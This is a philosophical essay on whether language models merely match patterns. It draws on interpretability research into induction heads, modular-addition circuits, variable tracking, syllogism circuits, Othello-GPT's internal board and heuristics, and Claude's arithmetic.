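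Shea thinks basic deep networks mostly take content-specific steps, because training gives them a large collection of separate links from inputs to outputs. The number of links needed grows quickly when the right response depends on a long history. If it depends on the last ten things an animal saw, and each could be any of ten things, there are ten billion possible histories. A system that needs a separate link for each will run out of resources, but one that stores what it saw and applies a single procedure to whatever it retrieves will not. Still, content-specific steps are fast and need little computation once a system has learned them. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both kinds of step.

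### Similarity as a general procedure

An operation can be content-general and still be matching, as one of Shea's main examples shows. Some AI systems that learn to play video games store the screens they have encountered and the reward that followed each one. The system compares each new screen with the stored ones and estimates its value from the most similar, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose the closest screen led to a reward of 8 and the next closest to a reward of 4. If the closest one gets three times the weight, the estimate is 7. Shea counts this calculation as content-general because it is the same whatever the screens show. But the system is clearly retrieving by resemblance, which is what many critics mean by pattern matching.

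Psychologists have long debated whether following a rule and judging by similarity are different processes. Suppose someone once fell ill after eating a mushroom with white gills, a brown cap and a short stem, and now finds one with white gills, a red cap and a tall stem. A rule against eating mushrooms with white gills forbids it. Judged by overall similarity, the new mushroom looks fairly safe, because it shares only one of the three properties with the first. On the traditional view, the two processes differ in kind because a rule either applies or doesn't and depends only on the properties it specifies, whereas similarity comes in degrees and depends on many properties.

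In 1998 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater pointed out that applying a rule and judging by similarity both involve comparing a new item with something stored. On their analysis, a rule requires an exact match with a stored condition that is more abstract than the item, such as "has white gills". Similarity allows a partial match with a stored example that is about as detailed as the item. They held that the distinction is real but hard to detect in experiments. Their distinction also allows for processes that are neither, such as recognizing an exact copy of a stored example.

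Emmanuel Pothos argued in 2005 that rules and similarity lie on a continuum. On this view, a rule is a similarity judgement in which only one or a few properties count. If a new mushroom shares its gills with a bad one, but not its cap or stem, and all three count equally, their similarity is about 0.33. If the gills get 60% of the weight, the similarity rises to 0.6. If the gills get all the weight, it is 1, and someone who judges by similarity will avoid exactly the mushrooms that a rule against those gills forbids.

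If Pothos is right, no point separates matching from rule-following, and for many processes there is no clear answer to whether premise 3 holds. But the continuum between matching and rule-following only concerns whether a rule applies. The mushroom rule has a fixed output, "don't eat it", while the rule about sparrows and meerkats has to build its output from parts of the input, taking "Oleg" from one premise and "skittish" from the other. Putting more weight on some property can change which stored case is closest, but it doesn't explain how a system constructs a conclusion about Oleg, whom it may never have encountered.

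Shea suggests defining a rule as a procedure that works the same way for all inputs, and an association as a content-specific step. This makes the difference clear, but it oddly implies that the system comparing game screens follows a rule, which is to judge by similarity.

### Inferences with a logical form

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set a higher standard. They call the simplest kind of inference a bare inferential transition, and a step from one representation to another must meet three conditions to count as one:

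- Both representations have parts that combine as words do in a sentence.
- The system's architecture includes a rule that leads from representations with the structure of the input to representations with the structure of the output.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

For example, a rule might lead from any thought of the form "X is an adjective noun" to "X is a noun". Someone who follows this rule and thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will also think that Bertha is a cow. The rule depends on how the parts of the thought fit together, not on what the thought is about. A picture of Bertha couldn't play the same role, because you can cut a picture anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene. A sentence has only certain meaningful parts, so "brown cow" is a part of "Bertha is a brown cow" in this sense, but "tha is a br" isn't.

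To follow the rule, the system only has to work so that inputs of the right form produce outputs of the right form unless something interferes. It doesn't need to represent the rule. If it did, it would need another rule for applying that one, and so on forever, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. But the rule must also be a logical one. A system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" may be following a rule, but the rule isn't logical, because it works only for rain.

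People seem to make such inferences without noticing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p flashed for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. Flashing p made q easier to process, but flashing q did not do the same for p, although the sentence had just brought both to mind. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions.

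Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If you learn that bananas are red and that someone has been playing a prank on you, you will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But an argument won't break your association between bananas and yellow, which takes many encounters with one without the other. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot because its weights stay fixed while people use it, so we have to look at how its steps work.

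The standard excludes a lot of human thinking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is merely an association unless the person also has the thought that red things are coloured.

Cameron Buckner has proposed a much lower standard, meant to include animals that reason without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, inference can consist of judging the similarity between rich representations, such as mental maps, guided by rules of thumb that suit the environment. A language model would meet this standard if it applied general, structure-sensitive procedures to its vectors instead of just activating memorized input-output pairs. This may be a good account of animal reasoning, but it can't support premise 3, because it counts judgements of similarity as inference, so a system could meet the standard by matching in a sophisticated way.

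### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not provide a new theory of the mind. They pointed out that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". This is easy to explain if the mind works like a conventional computer program, combining symbols according to rules, because both sentences have the same parts and structure. A neural network has no built-in symbols or rules for combining them. So either it fails to explain this ability, or it implements a conventional symbol system, and the explanation comes from that system.

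Both sides of this dilemma bear on premise 3. If networks can't reliably recombine familiar parts, their successes look like matching. If they can do so by implementing a symbol system, they do more than match, but they must meet something close to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's demanding standard.

Millière and Buckner review experiments that test recombination by keeping some structures out of the training data. In 2022 Yao and Koller reported that standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at producing new ones, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests represented the meanings of sentences, and transformers did much better once researchers removed them.

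In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it was only a sophisticated pattern matcher and that it still failed on trivial variations, such as instructions that required more repetitions than its training had included. But people aren't perfectly systematic either, so the dispute is partly about whether a network should match actual people or an ideal symbol system.

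A third possibility is that a network applies the same operation to many different contents while using vectors that don't behave like the symbols of a conventional program. Some of the mechanisms researchers have found seem to work this way.

### Copying what came next last time

One of the best-understood mechanisms in language models is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between tokens. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, explain how two such heads can continue the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat":

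1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, when the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head compares it with these records and finds the one that says "cat". The record is in the vector for "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

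This is literally pattern matching, since the heads find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it. But they don't rely on learned statistics about which words usually follow "cat", and they work just as well on a string of tokens that has never occurred before. The part of the vector that records the previous token works much like a variable in a program, because it can hold any token.

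Matches don't have to be exact either. If the text continues with "The dog", an induction head may still raise the probability of "sat", because the vectors for dogs and cats are similar. So one mechanism can cover much of the range that Pothos described, from copying after an exact match to generalizing by resemblance.

An induction head can appear to reason without applying a rule of logic. Given "If it is raining, the streets are wet. It is raining," it could match the last comma with the earlier one and copy "the streets are wet", which is the logically correct conclusion. But it would copy the same words after "It is false that it is raining," because it has no special procedure for "false". A rule of logic has to respond to words like "if" and "not", so the head makes no bare inferential transition here. It may still meet Buckner's lower standard, since it applies a general procedure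 to vectors and the procedure is sensitive to token order.

### Adding on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as they do on a clock. They then worked out that the trained network turns numbers into rotations, combines the rotations and converts the result back into a number.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network would turn 9 into 270 degrees and 5 into 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2 o'clock.

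The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 270 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150 degrees they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. To choose an answer, the network in effect subtracts the angle of each possible answer from this angle and uses the cosine of the difference as that answer's score. The score is 1 for the right answer, 2; about 0.87 for 1 and 3; and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

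The real network worked with 113 numbers, so neighbouring answers would have had almost the same score on a single clock. It separated them by adding up the scores from several clocks on which the same numbers sit at different angles.

The network's training data contained only 30% of the possible pairs, but it learned to add nearly all of the others correctly. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization by swapping fragments that behave alike. No two numbers behave alike in this task. For example, adding 9 to a number always gives a different result from adding 8 to it. All of the withheld pairs therefore lie outside coverage.

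It's less clear how general the operation is. The network treats every pair of numbers the same way, and Shea counts regular mathematical functions as content-general. But adding angles gives true answers only when the angles stand for numbers, while the inference about sparrows works for any subject, so content-generality seems to come in degrees. The network also combines the general step of adding angles with a memorized one. It had to learn an angle for each of the 113 numbers separately, so it would have no angle for a number that never occurred in training.

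The network makes no bare inferential transitions, because the points on its clock don't have parts as sentences do. Yet it goes beyond matching much more clearly than an induction head does. A standard that requires representations to resemble sentences therefore excludes one of the clearest cases.

### From memorizing to adding

Millière and Buckner describe three phases that Nanda and colleagues found in the network's training. At first the network memorized the training examples and did badly on new pairs. Then it gradually developed the circuit for adding rotations, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. In the last phase, a part of the training procedure that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

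Researchers call this sudden improvement grokking. The mechanism behind it has developed gradually, even though the improvement looks like a moment of insight from outside. Beckmann and Queloz add that in networks that grok, measures of internal complexity rise as the network memorizes, then fall just as it begins to generalize. This makes sense if the network replaces thousands of stored answers with one short procedure.

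The network was therefore mostly a look-up table at one point and an adding device at another, and for a while it was both, though its architecture and training objective stayed the same. So we can't tell from a network's architecture or training objective whether it only matches patterns.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn to add by a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. It averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of combining the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and so does the average of 8 and 6. The average of 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1, and so does the average of 11 and 3. All four pairs add up to 2 on the clock, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the average falls. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each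 other, such as 9 and 3, because their average is the centre of the clock, so the network needs further circles for such pairs. Some networks used both methods side by side. With either method, the network applies a general procedure to new pairs.

### Following a chain of variables

Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025) studied an operation closer to those of ordinary computer programs. They trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables, either directly or by way of other variables, such as:

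a = 7, b = 3, c = a, d = b, e = c

To find the value of e, the network has to go from e to c, from c to a, and from a to 7. The chains were up to four steps long, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains.

At the start of training, the network output random numbers. It then learned a shallow heuristic that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program. In the example, this heuristic would give 7 for both e and d, which is right only for e. Eventually the network learned to follow the chains. The researchers changed states inside the network and found that certain attention heads carry information from one assignment to the next, and that the network uses its vectors as a memory from which it can retrieve a given variable's value.

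Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of content-general computation, because the procedure depends on the program's structure but not on which variables or values appear in it. They leave open whether it also counts as a bare inferential transition. That depends on whether the network's vectors have the right kind of parts and whether its procedure is as robust as a rule in the architecture should be.

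Going from e to c and then to a looks like several retrievals in a row, just like going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Claude had to learn in training that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the links between variables come from the program the network is given and change from one program to the next. The network can't have stored those links in training, so it learned how to follow a link instead.

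Something similar happens in language models trained on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner cite Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models can track which properties belong to which things by adding a kind of label to the vectors that represent them. In a text where Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, for example, the vectors for Alice and Paris get one label and those for Bob and Rome get another. The labels don't depend on who Alice and Bob are, so the model can use them for people it has never come across.

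### When knowledge overrides logic

Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a general mechanism for syllogisms, arguments of the form "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". After "therefore all A are", a model that only copied what came next last time would tend to wrongly repeat B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise. The researchers found a circuit in language models that suppresses B, which lets the model answer C. The circuit works for many different choices of A, B and C.

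But knowledge of the world can override it. For example, "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals live on land" together imply that all whales live on land. The model has learned that whales live in the sea, and the parts of it that carry such knowledge may push it away from the valid conclusion.

This doesn't show that the circuit is merely a set of associations. People can reason, yet they are also more willing to accept invalid arguments when they find the conclusion believable. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, which were more accurate when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge.

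Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call some errors of this kind performance errors. They think a mind can have a logical rule even if it rarely follows that rule, as long as something outside the system that contains the rule causes the failures. But they hold that a belief alone can't stop a rule that is part of the architecture. In a study they cite, unbelievable conclusions hardly affected people's judgments of whether the conclusions followed logically. The same people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a conclusion was believable when its believability conflicted with its logical validity.

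To decide whether the circuit for syllogisms meets this standard, we would need to know whether the knowledge that overrides it belongs to the same system. Researchers have no agreed way to divide a language model into systems, so they can too easily count successes as evidence of the rule and failures as interference. Interventions can make this less arbitrary. If researchers switch off the parts that carry knowledge about whales and the model then gives the valid answer, interference is a good explanation for its earlier error. If the model still gets the answer wrong, the circuit is probably less general than it seemed.

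Fisher argues in *Distinctively Human* that language models lack concepts in Shea's sense, because a human concept of lavender gives access to what someone has seen and smelled as well as to words. But she thinks it is still an open question whether models share the human ability to reason abstractly.

### What premise 3 needs

Premise 3 is false by any of these standards, because it covers every operation on states that stand for things, and some of those operations are plain associations. A defender of the causal-state argument could replace it with the narrower premise that a process isn't pattern matching if it applies the right kind of operation to such states.

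An operation on internal states is more than a match if it is content-general and its answer doesn't come from stored training examples that resemble the input. The second condition excludes the system that compares game screens, which uses the same procedure for every screen but gets its answers from stored cases that resemble the new one. The network that adds on a clock and the one that follows chains of variables meet both conditions. Induction heads do too, since they match one part of the prompt with another. They are therefore a counterexample to the dismissal, which is about matching patterns in the training text.

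A critic might correctly point out that repetition is a common pattern in the training text, and that induction heads exist because of it. But in the same sense, addition is a pattern in the examples the clock network learned from, and logic is a pattern in the arguments students learn from. If "pattern matching" covers everything a system can learn from examples, we learn nothing from the charge about how a model produces its outputs.

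The narrower premise is plausible, but it requires more evidence. Changing a state and getting the expected output is no longer enough, because the Dallas experiment does that and the step from Texas to Austin still relies on a stored link. Researchers must also show that the operation works the same way for contents that training never connected with the answer, which they have done in most detail for small networks trained on a single task. The conclusion is also weaker, because a programmer could write an induction head's procedure in a few lines of code, and nobody would think that the program reasons or understands anything.

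Critics who insist that induction heads are pattern matchers could demand bare inferential transitions instead, so that a process goes beyond matching only when it follows the rules of logic. But it is not clear that any language model meets this standard, and it excludes both the network that adds on a clock and much of human thought. Following the rules of logic also involves matching, because to get from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", a system has to detect that the two occurrences of p are the same. Anyone who counts every process with a matching step as pattern matching would have to count logical inference too.

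## What was found inside models trained on board games and arithmetic

Both sides of the debate cite Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and could change its moves by editing that representation, which people who think language models represent the world take as support. Sceptics point to a closer look at the same network, which found a large collection of narrow rules. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, but new work on the network was still appearing in November 2026.

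### A game known only from its moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Here, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens with D6, the black discs on D4 and D6 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black.

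Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, represented each Othello game as a sequence of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The four central squares have no token because they are full from the start. After the opening move D6, the model's input is just the token for D6, although the colour of the disc on D5 affects which replies are legal. Nobody gave the model the rules or told it which squares are neighbours.

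One model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorizing games can't explain this. There are more than 24 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, so most long runs of moves in a new game never occurred in training. To check, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%. However, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training data may still have included many boards from the removed games, reached through other openings.

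### Finding the board and changing it

The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe may have computed the board itself, rather than reading it from the model. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, which partly addresses this concern, but the trained model might still have done only part of the calculation and the probe the rest.

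Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by using linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white, and a disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe only adds up evidence, so it can't express a rule in which the same evidence counts for black on one turn and for white on the next.

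Part of a probe's score is easy to achieve. For example, the list of moves is enough to tell which squares are empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with the predictions someone could make without working out colour changes, and found that the case for an internal board is strongest when the probes read squares as "mine" or "yours".

After the opening D6, White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. Suppose a researcher changes the model's internal state so that D5 is white again, but leaves the list of moves unchanged. On the changed board, C6 is illegal and D3, D7 and F5 are legal. If the model uses its internal board to predict moves, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the other three.

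Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind, each changing one square partway through a game. They adjusted the activations at several layers in a row, because later layers otherwise brought back information about the old board. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting missing and wrong moves as errors. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them.

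Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was only 0.06 errors. This is better evidence than the swap from Texas to California, because training can't have linked an impossible board to its legal moves. The test is like putting a 13 in the register of the machine that multiplies by table, but Othello-GPT passes where that machine fails. However, a rule that checks only three squares in a line would work the same way on an impossible board, because it ignores the other squares. The result therefore shows that the model doesn't store whole boards with their moves, but leaves open whether it has a general rule for trapping discs.

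### A separate rule for column four

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Jennifer Lin and three colleagues, 2024) examines how the network works out the board. When the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to column four, where it is a reasonable heuristic because a new disc at the top of a column often traps the discs below it. But the neuron responds only to whether the squares are occupied, not to whose discs are on them, so it sometimes fires wrongly and later layers have to correct the result.

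Other neurons each detect a line of discs that makes a particular move legal. Some respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game. Lin's team guessed that the whole algorithm is a collection of such heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact procedure running alongside them.

These rules are content-specific by Shea's test, because you can't predict what the network will do in column five from what it does in column four. A person who has learned what it means to trap a disc, by contrast, can do it anywhere on the board.

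The network's design makes this less surprising. A person would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a game, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for all its computation. The early layers working on the current move can't start from the previous move's finished board, because that board is complete only in the later layers. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that heuristics may be close to the best a network with this design can do.

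Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for neurons that follow rules about the board. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In one later layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced neurons like these with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately.

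Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, this cut a move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of the cases where a different pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their trees predict. In the other two-thirds of cases where the pattern made the move legal, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, which means the model has other ways of reaching it. One candidate they mention from other research is circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board instead of following local rules.

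The mixture also changes during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the correct legal moves increasingly often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the board is full by then and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so the model may be able to use a shortcut. But changing its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both.

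The model follows the rules somewhat less reliably towards the end of a game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by move 58. With linear probes, they could also tell legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, but they leave it to later work to find out whether such signals influence the model's moves.

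### Different moves, same board

A high rate of legal moves is limited evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players just fill the grid. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the grid, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

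Researchers proposed two stricter tests and ran them on the two original networks from 2022. If two orders of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If two boards differ and a continuation is legal on only one, the model should accept it there and reject it on the other. The researchers also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones, to see whether it could still finish the game legally.

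| Test by Vafa and colleagues | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Same continuations for the same board (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Finds continuations that tell two boards apart (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games with no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

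The network trained on random games passes the test easily. Two random games rarely reach the same board later in the game, so most of its test boards come from early on, when memorization is most plausible. But the continuations run to the end of the game, so memorized openings wouldn't be enough.

The championship network fails, although a probe could correctly read about 90% of the board's squares from its activations. It was trained on far fewer games, and experts avoid bad moves, so it had little chance to learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one.

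Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible, and probes could usually read the current intersection from their activations. But the street maps implied by the models' routes contained impossible streets, and when random detours replaced 1% of the turns, one model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

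In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested them against an opponent that chose legal moves that might provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was fully reliable. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the model itself preferred, and in 97% when the opponent searched for moves that would cause an error.

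Balogh and Jelasity also steered games towards positions where a probe misread the board. This provoked fewer illegal moves than random play against the same model. They conclude that the boards their probes read play no causal role in most of the models. I would not extend that conclusion to earlier layers.

Their probes read only the last layer, where the model has almost nothing left to compute, so they could have missed a representation of the board that the model used in earlier layers.

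### Learning something new about the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that has learned Othello relies on the board when it learns something else. They trained new networks on the game and then gave each one 100 sequences of moves labelled 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that all sequences leading to the same board had the same label. A network that relies on the board should apply the label it learned for one sequence to other sequences that lead to the same board.

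On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. For treating different boards differently, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84. The trained networks tended to lump together boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to play.

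Another result in the same paper is more favourable. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without that earlier training. Learning the game had evidently left it with useful information about the board, even if it didn't use that information when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

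Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

### How both descriptions can be true

Othello-GPT represents the board as a collection of values. Many narrow rules help set these values, and many others use them. For example, several rules push the value for D5 towards "mine" or "yours", and their combined result is nearly always right. Other rules then use that value to determine whether C6 or D3 is a legal move. Othello-GPT can therefore fairly be said to have both a "world model" (the values) and a "bag of heuristics" (the rules).

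This is why the interventions worked. When a researcher changes the value for D5, the rules that use it stay the same, so they make moves that fit the new value more likely. This would happen whether one general rule or a hundred local ones had set the original value.

Having an internal board also makes the heuristics much more powerful. Suppose D5 can turn white in ten ways and ten possible moves depend on its colour. With a shared value for D5, the network needs ten rules to set the value and ten to use it, instead of 100 rules connecting each way with each move. Because the network uses this value to work out which moves are possible, it can handle combinations that never came up in training.

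The weak results from 2025 are also consistent with this. Training rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, so they would have gained little by keeping details of the board that no legal move depended on.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of the game's rules as well as its board. The evidence for the board model is much better. Othello-GPT has a special version of the disc-trapping rule for column four, which it would not need if it had learned the general rule. Othello-GPT is therefore excellent evidence for premise 2 of the causal-state argument, that some outputs come from operations on states that stand for things. But it provides weaker evidence that those operations are content-general than the network that does clock arithmetic (modular addition).

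### Adding 36 and 59

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in 2024, studying language models trained on ordinary text. They found that a small share of the neurons does most of the arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and favours answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers in the nineties and another answers ending in 5. Neither neuron determines the sum alone, but both favour 95. The researchers concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. Vafa and colleagues cite this in support of their own findings.

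In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers. It used two main routes at once:

- One route worked out the rough size of the answer, by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at about 92.
- The other dealt with the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to an answer ending in 5.

The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the routes together pick out 95. The answer will still be right if the estimate is off by as much as 4 in either direction. The procedure never carries a one, which fits the finding by Sutter, Yao and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B hardly relied on its supposed carry.

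The last-digit route looks like a small memorized table, with one entry for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The model also used what it had learned about digits in quite different texts, where nobody had written a sum. For example, the same feature helped to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

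Each route on its own is close to pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. The numbers 36 and 46 are interchangeable if only the last digit matters, and 36 and 37 are interchangeable if only the rough size matters. But no two numbers are interchangeable in the whole sum. A model that matches on parts of the answer and then combines them can therefore get sums right that it could not have reached by swapping whole numbers. Claude may also have memorized some two-digit sums, since they are common in text.

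### Parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz use the term "parallel mechanisms" for models' tendency to run several processes side by side. Examples are Claude's two routes to Austin and Othello-GPT's use of both its internal board and shortcuts late in the game. This tendency is their main reason for thinking that models understand things very differently from people.

The network trained on clock arithmetic dropped its memorized answers once it could add, but Claude and Othello-GPT seem to keep their narrow rules and associations and add more general mechanisms to them. This complicates the highest of the three tiers, principled understanding.

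So even for a single output such as "Austin", we may not be able to say simply whether a model matched patterns or did something more. This is a problem for the charge that models only match patterns, which allows only one kind of process, and for anyone who credits the whole answer to the more impressive process.

Beckmann and Queloz may overstate how much models differ from people, at least in arithmetic. Many adults know 6 + 9 by heart and also estimate the total to check their answer. The difference is clearer in Othello, because a person who can trap discs in one column doesn't have to learn how to do it again in the next.

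### From some outputs to the rest

Yetman claims only that representations drive the behaviour of language models "at least in some cases". The experiments on Othello give good reasons not to assume that models usually work this way. The two networks from 2022 had the same design and learned the same game, but only one had a coherent internal representation of the board. Even a single network found legal moves differently in the middle of the game than at the end.

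It is also unsafe to generalize from one model's heuristics or errors to other models and tasks. Heuristics for two-digit sums don't show that a chatbot uses similar heuristics to solve a planning problem with hundreds of blocks, and a chess model's illegal moves don't show that Othello-GPT lacks an internal representation of the board.

The published evidence is also selective. Researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to trace, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and those may well come from the prompts that a model handles most simply. A fair estimate of how often models go beyond pattern matching would need a random sample of ordinary outputs, including those nobody can explain.

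In two studies from 2023, researchers could interpret few of the individual neurons in language models. An automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network with more things to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated things.

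Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that a neuron that seems to do unrelated things usually started by doing one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

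Progress alone can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 90%. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models but warns that the figure also depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity you include. The audits are preliminary, and the essay presents its main claim as a working hypothesis.

Even if the 90% is right, knowing what a neuron responds to is far from knowing how a network produces an answer. Simple rules describe nearly half the neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT, yet switching off the neurons for a pattern usually doesn't suppress the corresponding move. The neuron for A4 has a single clear function, which is to apply a heuristic. A model could be clean in Cammarata's sense and still consist entirely of rules like that one.

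The essay matters more for how researchers study models. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace features in a substitute for Claude, and Beckmann and Queloz note that features from some substitutes fail on new data or reflect statistical accidents. If researchers can interpret a network's own neurons, they can trace its computations directly and could start to count how many of its outputs depend on general procedures.

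## Why neither behaviour nor low-level description settles the matter

Systems that behave alike can work in different ways, so the hard examinations a language model passes or the easy questions it fails can't settle whether it reasons or only matches patterns. A single system can also have several true descriptions, so saying that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word doesn't settle the question either. Tracing what happens inside a model is slow, and many people rely on these arguments instead.

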